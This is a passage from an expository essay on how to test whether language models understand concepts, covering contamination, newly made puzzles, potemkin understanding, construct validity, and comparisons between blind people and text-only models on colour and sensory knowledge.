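| Applying an explanation | The model explains what moving an object does to an inventory, then corrects one that lists the mug in two places | The model can only recite the explanation |

### Questions the model cannot have seen

Language models train on much of the public web, which includes many published tests and their answers. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions in training data. It can be hard to spot from a score, because a remembered answer earns the same credit as one the model worked out. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found a likely case in AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, by looking at how much text a model produced. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, on a low effort setting,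 correctly answered two problems from the 2025 competition using about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden working. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition, held after the model's training data ended, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. It had probably remembered the 2025 answers.

Writing new questions is the obvious remedy. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) did this for a type of puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, a collection public since 2023, sorts 160 of these puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside". Mondorf and colleagues built a program that generates new puzzles for the same concepts, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Eight models averaged 54.39 per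 cent on the old puzzles and 31.18 per cent on the new ones.

Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the new puzzles may also be harder. In the old counting puzzles, for example, the solver usually draws the count as a separate bar, whereas in the new ones it has to paint coloured stripes over the original grid. The models also ranked similarly on both sets, which would be unlikely if some had memorised far more than others. Testing people who had never seen either set would show how much harder the new one is.

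### Changing a rule

A model can't have memorised the answer to a new question, but it may have memorised a routine for answering it. To test for routines, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put models in imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. In another, Decay World, a single decay rate applies across four very different domains. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each made five attempts at a three-stage test in Decay World. Claude passed the first stage, which tested whether it could work out the law, four times, GPT twice and Gemini once. None of the 15 attempts passed all three stages.

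The models could often describe the decay in each domain separately but missed that one rate governed them all. This is quite different from ignoring the new world and reciting ordinary physics. A student who gave such an answer would get partial credit, which the score of 0 out of 15 doesn't reflect.

*CORE* (2025) gives a smaller example from GPT-4o, a model that has since been superseded. The rational root theorem concerns equations with whole-number coefficients, such as $2x^2 - x - 3 = 0$. If a fraction in lowest terms solves the equation, its numerator divides the last coefficient and its denominator divides the first. Here 3/2 is a solution, and 3 divides 3 and 2 divides 2. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly, but when a problem swapped the numerator and the denominator, it reasoned as if they were in their usual places and reached the wrong conclusion.

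### Invented words and nameless rules

Experimenters who test infants make up words such as "modi" so that no child can have learned them at home. Invented words serve the same purpose with language models, but if "dax" just means "mug", a model can swap the familiar word back in and answer the original question. A better definition cuts across familiar categories, such as "any container that someone has left upside down". Failures would also need checking, because the tokenizer may split a nonsense word into unusual tokens and cause errors unrelated to its meaning.

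ARC puzzles give the solver a few examples of a rule without naming or describing it, so a model has little to associate the rule with. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their puzzles ten test grids that followed the same rule. The best model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48 per cent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.21 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17 per cent.

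With only one grid per puzzle, this model would therefore have received credit for many rules it could not apply reliably. But if its errors had been spread evenly at random, it would have solved all ten grids for only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its successes were clustered, so it seems to have grasped some rules well and others only partly.

Like the pupil who writes 1, 4, 9 and 16, a model that has seen only three examples may understandably find a partial rule, which fits all three but fails on the next case. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by training a small network from scratch on the puzzles. The network solved all ten grids for 2 per cent of the puzzles when given three examples of each rule, and for 58.3 per cent when given 24.

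### The same question in other words

A model that understands a question should give the same answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) describes a study in which GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives and saving humans over animals in moral dilemmas. Many of these preferences reversed when Oh and Demberg later changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A preference that depends on the labels is hard to describe as a view about lives. Lin also cites studies in which accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points when researchers changed details such as spacing, punctuation or the order of the examples in the prompt. Most of this work dates from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to such changes.

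Rewording is a weak test on its own, because a system that ignores the words will pass it, as the robot arm in *LIBERO-PRO* probably would have. Changing a rule is also weak on its own, because an erratic system will sometimes change its answer to the right one by chance. The two tests work better together, since a model that understands the story about the mug should give the same answer when only the phrasing changes and a different one when the mug ends up somewhere else.

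### How many correct answers are enough?

Suppose a model answers $n$ randomly chosen questions and gets them all right. If it would get a fraction $e$ of all such questions wrong, the probability of a perfect run is $(1-e)^n$. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, testers reject any value of $e$ that would make the run less likely than 1 in 20. An error rate $e$ therefore survives only while

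$$(1 - e)^n \geq 0.05$$

Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 correct answers in a row, since $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.07$. More generally, $n$ correct answers in a row put the error rate below about $3/n$. The same formula works for failures. If the three models are treated as one, 15 failures in 15 attempts at Decay World are compatible with a success rate as high as 18 per cent.

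The bound holds only for questions drawn at random in the same way as those in the test. If all 299 stories take place in kitchens, it doesn't cover stories in garages. Similarly, LOOK-UP could be right about every whole second and have no answer for 2.5. Rewording the same stories to lengthen a test doesn't help either. Thirty stories in ten wordings each make 300 questions, but a model that can handle a story in one wording can probably handle it in most of the others, so the 300 answers carry less information than the formula assumes.

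Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, use bounds of this kind in a formal definition of understanding. Nobody understands in general, they point out, but only some subject, such as arithmetic or Buddhism. They represent a subject by a set of questions $Q$, a probability distribution $\Delta_Q$ that says how likely each question is to come up, and a function $S$ that scores an answer from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system that answers question $q$ with $ans(q)$ understands the subject if and only if

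$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \Delta_Q}\left[S(q, ans(q))\right] \geq PG \quad \text{and} \quad P_{q \sim \Delta_Q}\left(S(q, ans(q)) = 0\right) \leq RID$$

The model's average score must reach a passing grade $PG$, such as 0.7, and the probability of a ridiculous answer must not exceed a tiny limit $RID$. Ordinary mistakes are allowed. "I don't know" is scored like any other answer, so it gets a low score if the question is 1 + 1 but a very high score if the question is a famous unsolved problem.

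About 1,000 questions are often enough to check a system's average score, but checking that ridiculous answers are rare enough takes many more. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest setting the limit so that a system has a 95 per cent chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, or roughly 1 ridiculous answer in 2,000. For a system that has given none in $n$ questions, their bound on the rate $e$ of ridiculous answers is equivalent to $(1-e)^n \geq 0.05$, so it takes almost 6,000 questions without one to show that the system meets the limit. If the system gives three ridiculous answers, even 10,000 questions are too few. Paying human markers 10 dollars an answer to mark 10,000 answers would cost 100,000 dollars, and the developers would have to pay again whenever they retrained the model.

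Leyton-Brown and Shoham mean this as a definition of understanding, not only a test for it. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing is our idea of its practical effects. In Wittgenstein's terms, good enough answers are a criterion of understanding, and Block's machine, which has every conversation on file, would satisfy it. In 2024 they concluded that language models did not understand any subjects except the narrowest, because the models gave ridiculous answers. They considered only understanding shown by answering questions, though they granted that we might well say a dog understands a command because it obeys.

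Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that testers can ask fewer questions if they also ask for explanations. Suppose a subject is half multiplication and half literature. If a system states a correct procedure for multiplying, the testers can ask only about literature, and each question then narrows the bounds as much as two to four questions drawn from the whole subject. Leyton-Brown and Shoham state that this assumes the system really used the procedure it gave and would use it reliably.

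### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, examined what happens when such assumptions fail. They first asked why short exams work for people. An exam on haiku can't include every poem, yet a few good questions seem to be enough. They explain this by arguing that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question will expose the mistake.

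To put this formally, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0, 1\}$ that marks each string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that a human might have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ such that, for every $f \in \mathcal{F}_h$,

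$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*$$

In other words, no human who gets the keystone right can have the concept wrong. Now let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. If $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, a keystone for people is also a valid test for models. (It would be enough for $\mathcal{F}_l$ to be contained in $\mathcal{F}_h$, because a model with fewer ways of going wrong than people would do no harm to the test.)

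Suppose that people only ever think a haiku's lines have 5-7-5 or 5-8-5 syllables. Asking how many syllables the middle line has is then a keystone. A model might answer "seven" and still accept any three-line poem as a haiku. No person interprets the term that way, so nobody designed the exam to catch it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of legend, and each string the model gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

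"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for potemkins, which in this test were cases where a model defined a concept correctly but failed to apply it. The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to say whether given examples were instances of it, generate an instance that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became or stopped being an instance. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, then agreed that it did not rhyme.

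The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The last two are plain error rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which gets half the examples right. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5 per cent of the examples.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger and makes them harder to read. This is a reasonable complaint, but the post then halves all three columns, and Mancoridis and colleagues say they scaled only the classification values. The post also objects to the source of some examples. For psychological biases, the researchers used 40 comments from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", labelled by behavioural scientists, and some of the models' "errors"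 may be defensible disagreements about what a stranger was thinking.

Its main objection is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions that they cannot use. If some people can define a haiku but not recognise one, their interpretation belongs to $\mathcal{F}_h$, and a definition is not a keystone even for people. The models' failures would then show that definitions are a poor test of anyone. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried larger keystones, which consisted of a definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten more questions right, and a model that answers 95 per cent of questions correctly would do that only 60 per cent of the time.

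The post's author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, which seems right at least for the rhyme scheme. A person who can explain ABAB and can hear that two words don't rhyme would rarely put them in rhyming positions.

The rhyme also points to a problem with the formal account, which gives each model a single interpretation $f$. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate conversation, to judge whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, the rate of disagreement between the two answers was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. A model with a high rate of disagreement is better described as switching between several interpretations of the concept than as having one odd interpretation.

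### The same test on newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the idea to ARC puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving a puzzle in the ordinary way, the model had to use the same rule in five others:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- say which of five pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
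- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it.

A program checked every answer, so the scores did not depend on labels that people might dispute, as they might for a Reddit comment. The three models named above solved between 84 and 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way. Each of the five models in the study managed all five other uses on between 21 and 58 per cent of these puzzles, which was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary solving rate. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues had made by hand and kept unpublished, each model managed all five on between 1 and 8 per cent.

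Some of the drop comes from requiring success at all five uses, since a model that succeeded at each one 90 per cent of the time, independently, would manage all five only 59 per cent of the time. Results also vary by chance between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 public puzzles on one run and 188 on another, but only 146 of them were the same. The human check was again limited, since two or three members of the team tried each new puzzle in the ordinary way and nobody measured how well people repair grids or work backwards. But requiring five successes doesn't explain why the models often contradicted a rule that they had correctly written down as a program, so potemkins did not disappear with the models of 2025.

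A model's agreement with itself does not guarantee that it can be trusted. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In each test, a model produced something with a given property, then judged whether it had that property. When the models judged their own valid examples, their agreement averaged 0.89, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared consistency with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, they found that the more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes.

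With ten models, this pattern is suggestive at best, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. Much of the pattern also came from one test, in which the model deliberately gave an incomplete justification and then had to judge it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves of everything will approve of its own good examples, but also of advice that leaves out when to call an ambulance. We should expect a model that understands to be consistent, but a model can also be consistently mistaken.

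### Failing for the wrong reason

Most of these controls try to catch models that succeed without understanding, but a strict tester can easily make the opposite error and fail a model that does understand. Beger and colleagues, for example, ran most of their models on low reasoning effort to save money. The effect of reasoning effort varies with the task but can be large. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) asked six models to count letters, a task language models are known for getting wrong. They were right in 80.3 per cent of 3,000 attempts without reasoning, and in 99.3 per cent with high reasoning effort. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition.

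Extra reasoning can remove a gap that looks like a potemkin. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable ones. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. On the simplest tasks, their listing scores were lower by 0.26 and 0.08 respectively. A critic could have concluded that the models recognised correct answers without grasping what made them correct. When the models could reason first, the gap closed on tasks where they could work through a rule step by step.

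Under Millière and Rathkopf's test, a model that fails because it has to answer at once has a fair excuse, since nobody thinks that counting letters means counting them instantly. A model that fails because of a clumsy connection to other software also has a fair excuse. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote formal logical rules using software tools. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, failed on 17 of 24 samples because it garbled the tools' names and the software rejected its requests, so those failures don't measure its ability to write logical rules.

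Other cases are less clear. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can use what they know about other people's minds. A Llama model identified what a character knew or believed in 99.4 per cent of cases, but was right on only 27.5 per cent of questions that required it to apply this knowledge. For example, such a model might say correctly that Anna did not see Tom move the mug to the sink, and then wrongly predict that she will look for it there. Help in the prompt and further training each closed some of the gap.

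These two remedies provide different kinds of evidence. If the model succeeds after a general reminder to think about what Anna has seen, it probably had the capacity and failed to use it. A more specific hint might give away the answer. Further training might create the capacity rather than reveal it, just as a student who passes after a month of lessons has not shown that she understood the subject at the first attempt. A failure is easiest to excuse when the model succeeds with help that contains nothing about the right answer, such as extra time to reason.

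### Does the test measure what its name says?

Even a test with all these controls can measure something other than understanding. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its *construct validity*, and they have debated the concept since the 1950s. Language model researchers have begun to draw on that debate.

For decades, researchers have tested language understanding using coreference, the link between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "it" and "the green mug". In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found that popular tests define coreference in different ways and rank the same systems differently, so a high score on one test is hard to interpret as skill at coreference in general. Models that did well on standard tests also often failed to generalise as a person would when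 the context changed slightly.

Comparing model rankings is a simple check that works for other tests too. In the study by Mondorf and colleagues, models ranked similarly on old and new puzzles, which suggests that both sets measure much the same thing. In *PotARCin*, the model that was worst at ordinary puzzle-solving was not the worst at using the rules in all five other ways, so ordinary puzzle-solving evidently doesn't fully measure whether a model has the rule.

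Lin questions the use of tests from human psychology on language models. A questionnaire that is valid for people does not stay valid when a model fills it in, because the evidence for its validity came from people. Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Lin recommends defining a separate counterpart of the human trait for models, which keeps the trait's role in the theory but does not presuppose human experience. Lin also asks for stronger evidence as claims become more ambitious. For example, saying that a model is anxious requires much more evidence than using a model to sort survey answers, which requires little more than a check of its accuracy.

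Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. On Denny Borsboom's *causal* account, the capacity must exist inside the test-taker and cause the score. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's *inferential* account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *nomological* account, from 1955, defines a capacity by its relations to other capacities and to observable behaviour. On this account, a test of reasoning is valid if its scores relate to scores for other capacities, such as memory and mathematics, as the theory of reasoning predicts.

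Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding for language models, because researchers have found internal mechanisms only for narrow things like adding numbers or recognising the Golden Gate Bridge. Mondorf and colleagues show some of what the account would involve. They examined how Qwen3.5-27B represents puzzles internally and tested whether puzzles of the same type lie closer together than puzzles of different types. When they grouped puzzles by operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, this was true up to 73.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. At the same point in the network, the figure was 64.5 per cent when they grouped puzzles by the concepts that give the test its name. Concepts such as "inside and outside" may therefore describe how people group the puzzles better than how the model does, although nobody has yet shown that the model uses either grouping to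 find its answers.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account and advises researchers to draw up the network before they write the test. Otherwise they tend to build the test from whatever is easy to collect and leave out important parts of the capacity, a fault known as *construct underrepresentation*. Freiesleben also advises starting from human psychology, so that words like "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning, and accepting that the relations may turn out differently in models. Keystones depend on one such relation. Asking for a definition is useful in an exam because people who can define a concept can usually use it, but Mancoridis and colleagues found this link weaker in models.

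Researchers can give a language model a thousand different tests without fatigue affecting the results, which makes such networks easier to study. But it is harder to find enough independent subjects. Psychologists can test thousands of unrelated people, while there are only a few dozen leading models, and many of them were trained on much the same text.

For absent objects, a network of related abilities might include those that the animal and infant experiments tested separately. A model that keeps track of a mug through a story should also be good at saying when the mug is no longer in the kitchen, and at revising its description when told that the handle has broken off. It should do about as well with a made-up object, such as a "dax", as with a mug. If scores on these tasks turned out to be unrelated across models, their average would not measure a single capacity, however many questions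 the tests included.

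## How much can be learned about unseen things from words alone?

The story about Tom and the green mug contains everything a listener needs to say where the mug is. Real instructions usually leave out some of what the listener needs. Someone who asks for the ripe bananas doesn't say what they look like, and a text-only model can only have learned that from words. A person born blind also has to learn about colour from words, because nobody can hear or touch a colour.

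Philosophers traditionally thought that people could learn little about unseen things from words alone. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) quotes the neuroscientist Marina Bedny on an intuition, going back to John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" and tomatoes are "red", but only as arbitrary facts, without any deeper understanding of colour. Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have found almost the reverse.

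### Yellow bananas and black polar bears

In their main study of colour, published in 2021, Judy Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults for the common colours of 54 objects (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*). Almost all the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did. Rosen's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* reports that some blind participants thought polar bears were black so that they could absorb heat. This is wrong, but it is a sensible guess about an animal that lives in the cold.

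The groups agreed much better about how colours vary. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two books. Kim and colleagues also asked whether two people would be likely to do the same thing with an object. Both groups rated this as more likely for manufactured objects such as cars than for natural ones such as leaves, so they had not simply given natural things higher ratings on every question.

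Participants could still have learned their answers from remarks about strawberries and stop signs, so Kim and colleagues asked them to imagine a remote island full of unknown objects. These included green gems called "Enly", which the islanders used for power, and a yellow "Kanpa", which sprayed odourless chemicals in the home. Participants judged how likely the next Enly was to be the same colour as the first. Nobody had seen or heard of an Enly before, so both sighted and blind participants had to rely on the description alone.

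The blind and sighted participants' ratings followed the same pattern as for real objects, and the two groups did not differ reliably. For real natural objects, the blind participants had been slightly less sure that two of a kind would match. We would expect both results if sight mainly supplies facts about particular things, while conversation is enough to learn the general principles.

*Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) cites earlier work in which blind and sighted people sorted most things into similar categories. But the blind participants' answers varied much more for colours, apparently depending on how each had come across colour words.

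### Knowing which way, but not by how much

Words may also convey that one thing affects another better than they convey how strongly. In *A formal model of intuitive theories of vision*, Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024) described short scenes to 20 adults born blind and 40 sighted adults. In each scene, an observer glances or stares at another person who is right next to them, across the street or at the far end of the block. Participants rated how likely the observer was to notice features such as the other person's hat, eye colour or pea-sized mole.

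The researchers fitted a formula to the ratings:

$$\log v = \beta_0 + \beta_d \log(\text{distance}) + \beta_s \log(\text{size}) + \beta_t\, t$$

Here $v$ is how visible the feature is, and $t$ is 1 for a stare and −1 for a glance. Each $\beta$ after the first is the weight participants gave to one factor. In optics, the apparent size of a small object is roughly its size divided by its distance, which corresponds to $\beta_s = 1$ and $\beta_d = -1$.

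All the groups judged features harder to see from farther away, and easier to see if they were larger or looked at for longer. But the weight on distance was only −0.12 for the blind participants, compared with −0.36 for sighted people of similar age and −0.26 for a younger sighted group. The far end of the block was about 130 times as far away as "right next to". On the formula's scale, a feature at the far end kept about 56 per cent of its visibility according to the blind participants, about 17 per cent according to the sighted people of similar age, and about 28 per cent according to the younger group.

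Wang and colleagues think that sight refines these amounts, because people usually say "near" or "far" without giving a figure. That is plausible, but the two sighted groups also differed from each other by 0.10, so something besides sight must affect the weight.

An earlier study by Kim and colleagues fits the same account. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) report in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* that the study's blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

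### How many colours does a fairy tale book have?

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped only one of the objects do its job. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers.

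Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that function better when colourful. A separate group of sighted people had rated how much colourfulness helped each object's function, and these ratings correlated at .84 with sighted participants' estimates and .82 with blind participants' estimates. A correlation of 1 means that two lists put the objects in the same order, and 0 means that the lists are unrelated.

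The pairs allow a stricter comparison. Two people might agree overall just because both think books have more colours than pills. Subtracting the colours of the manual from those of the fairy tale book removes anything the two books share.

| Who was compared | Agreement on all 60 objects | Agreement on the differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of sighted people | .72 | .86 |
| Blind and sighted people | .59 | .51 |
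| GPT-4 and blind people | .50 | .60 |
| GPT-4 and sighted people | .50 | .23 |

The two columns are not comparable because the first averages the correlations of individual participants, while the second uses group averages. In the second column, GPT-4's responses correlated with those of the blind participants, but not reliably with those of the sighted participants.

Visual memory is a likely reason. One sighted participant explained an estimate by recalling that the fairy tale books at home were colourful. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that such memories may be why sighted people agreed with each other about the pairs more than they agreed with blind people. Like the blind participants, GPT-4 had to rely on what people say about objects and what the objects are for, so its estimates could be expected to differ from sighted people's in some of the same cases.

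The blind participants' differences did correlate with the sighted participants', at .51, even though the blind participants had no visual memories to draw on. From this, Hauptman and colleagues conclude that blind people and GPT-4 had apparently learned from language in partly different ways.

Both interpretations depend on only 30 pairs, and Hauptman and colleagues report no direct test of whether .60 differs from .23. A rough calculation from the published correlations gives about a 3 per cent chance of a gap that large if GPT-4 agreed equally well with both groups. The gap is probably real, but the experiment is worth repeating with more objects.

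It is also unclear whether GPT-4 learned from text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe it as trained exclusively on text, but Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, class it among the models also trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues prompted it only with text, but its training could still have included images. If the training data included pictures of fairy tale books, GPT-4's answers are weaker evidence about what can be learned from words alone.

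The participants also explained their estimates. One blind participant said that fairy tale books are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Another thought that a manual would need a single colour so that people could find it among other booklets. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the fairy tale book, that colourful illustrations make the stories more engaging. But its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen". A sighted person might say this, but it can't be a true account of how a text-only model reached its answer.

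### Remembering and working out

The blind participants were better at working out colours than at recalling them. With a language model, it is hard to tell which of these it has done. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, colours a blind person might well never have heard mentioned for these animals. GPT-4 was trained on so much text that almost any colour it gives may have been stated explicitly there. Smaller models are less reliable and sometimes call bananas green. People rarely mention that a banana is yellow, so text overrepresents unusual colours.

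Giving the correct colour for a familiar object is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked anything out. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a causal theory of colourfulness or relies on its enormous memory. One of its answers suggests that it did not reason as the human participants did. Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its average for all the objects, while the blind participants put the tape slightly above their average and the sighted participants slightly below theirs. GPT-4 may have counted every colour that shops sell the tape in, instead of the colours on one roll.

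Questions about an invented island would help separate memory from inference in models, as they did in people. The questions should use new invented objects, because the original Enly and Kanpa have been on the web since 2021 and may be in the models' training data.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

Colour is only one property, and people talk about it a great deal. Xu, Peng and their colleagues studied 18 features across about 4,442 words. They compared ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with two large collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, did not directly concern the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, including smell and sensations inside the body. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso.

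People's ratings differ, so Xu and colleagues used people's agreement with each other as their standard. A model met it if its agreement with people was not detectably lower. Across seven non-sensory features, the four models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons. They met it in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those were by GPT-4.

The researchers also compared how similar the words were to each other. "Pasta" and "roses" might both score highly for smell, but pasta is more like noodles than roses when sight and taste are included. By this measure, agreement in OpenAI's two models was highest for non-sensory features, lower for sensory ones and lowest for movement. In Google's models, agreement was about equally low for the senses and movement.

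Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely describe their movements in words, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. More text about movement could help in the first case but would help less in the second.

The ratings are limited evidence of practical knowledge. When the researchers first asked how much "you" experience a thing, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead. This meant the models were estimating other people's experience. A model could correctly explain how to lift a full mug without spilling it even if it misjudged how strongly people connect "mug" with their hands, and matching the human rating exactly would not guarantee good advice about lifting.

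### Do pictures help?

GPT-4 agreed with people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, especially about features connected with sight. How strongly a feature was connected with sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across features, and about 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The gains also extended to features connected with touch, perhaps because people learn about shape through both senses.

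Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that training on images brought the models closer to people. But GPT-4 was also newer and more capable in other ways. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. On a test of sensory words in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models that took images did about as well as their text-only counterparts, or worse. The best score, 72.21 per cent, came from BERT, a text-only model from 2018.

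Text alone can teach a model a good deal about which things people find similar. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the text-only model LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. After 24 examples of other descriptions with their words, it was right 89.45 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave it a misleading example that paired the description being tested with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, which a simple table of descriptions and labels would not do.

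They then used the model's internal activity to predict human judgements about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out. The predictions were right 52.41 per cent of the time, compared with 43.49 per cent for an older method based on word vectors and 33 per cent for guessing. So a model that had never seen a picture could partly predict how people would group pictures. This is compatible with the poor sensory ratings, because a model can learn that pasta is like noodles without learning how much of the likeness people get from smell.

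*Telling Is Not Seeing* (October 2026) separates being told about a way of seeing from being shown it. It used a standard test in which the viewer puts 15 coloured caps in order of hue. Colour-blind people mix up different hues depending on whether they are red-blind, green-blind or blue-blind. The researchers told multimodal models in words that they had one of these conditions and counted how often the models' mistakes matched it, over 20 arrangements for each type. For red-blindness the scores were only 2 and 7 out of 20, because the models usually made the mistakes of a green-blind person instead.

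When the researchers changed the colours in the images to look as they would to a colour-blind person, and did not mention colour-blindness, the models scored between 54 and 59 out of 60 across the three types. The earlier description had told them which type of colour-blindness to imitate and which type of cell in the eye was missing. From that description, they seemed to know what sort of effect to expect without getting its details right, like the blind participants who knew that distance makes things harder to see but gave it too little weight.

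### What comes up without prompting

In all the rating studies, the model is told which features to think about. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models produce when nobody mentions the features. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a list of 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. Someone who hears "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations between words.

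The models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people, but in response to different words. For each category, the researchers correlated how often each word prompted it in people with how often it did in a model. The best model's correlation, averaged over the four categories, was .38, while two groups of people would reach about .97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

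When the same models rated 751 nouns on 14 named features, such as colour, touch and emotion, the best one reached .76, against about .87 for people. On this task, larger models did perform better. Differences in the words used can't explain the contrast between the two tasks, because on 93 words that appeared in both, the models reached 78.4 per cent of the human level when rating and 31.8 per cent when answering freely.

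Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but do not use it as people do. They looked inside two of the smaller models, from Google's Gemma family, whose ratings of sensory features were well below the human level. They found internal patterns that correlated with most of the human ratings at about .6 to .8, in some cases more closely than the models' own ratings did. This resembles the gap between competence and performance in Hu and Frank's grammar experiment, where asking the model directly hid some of its ability.

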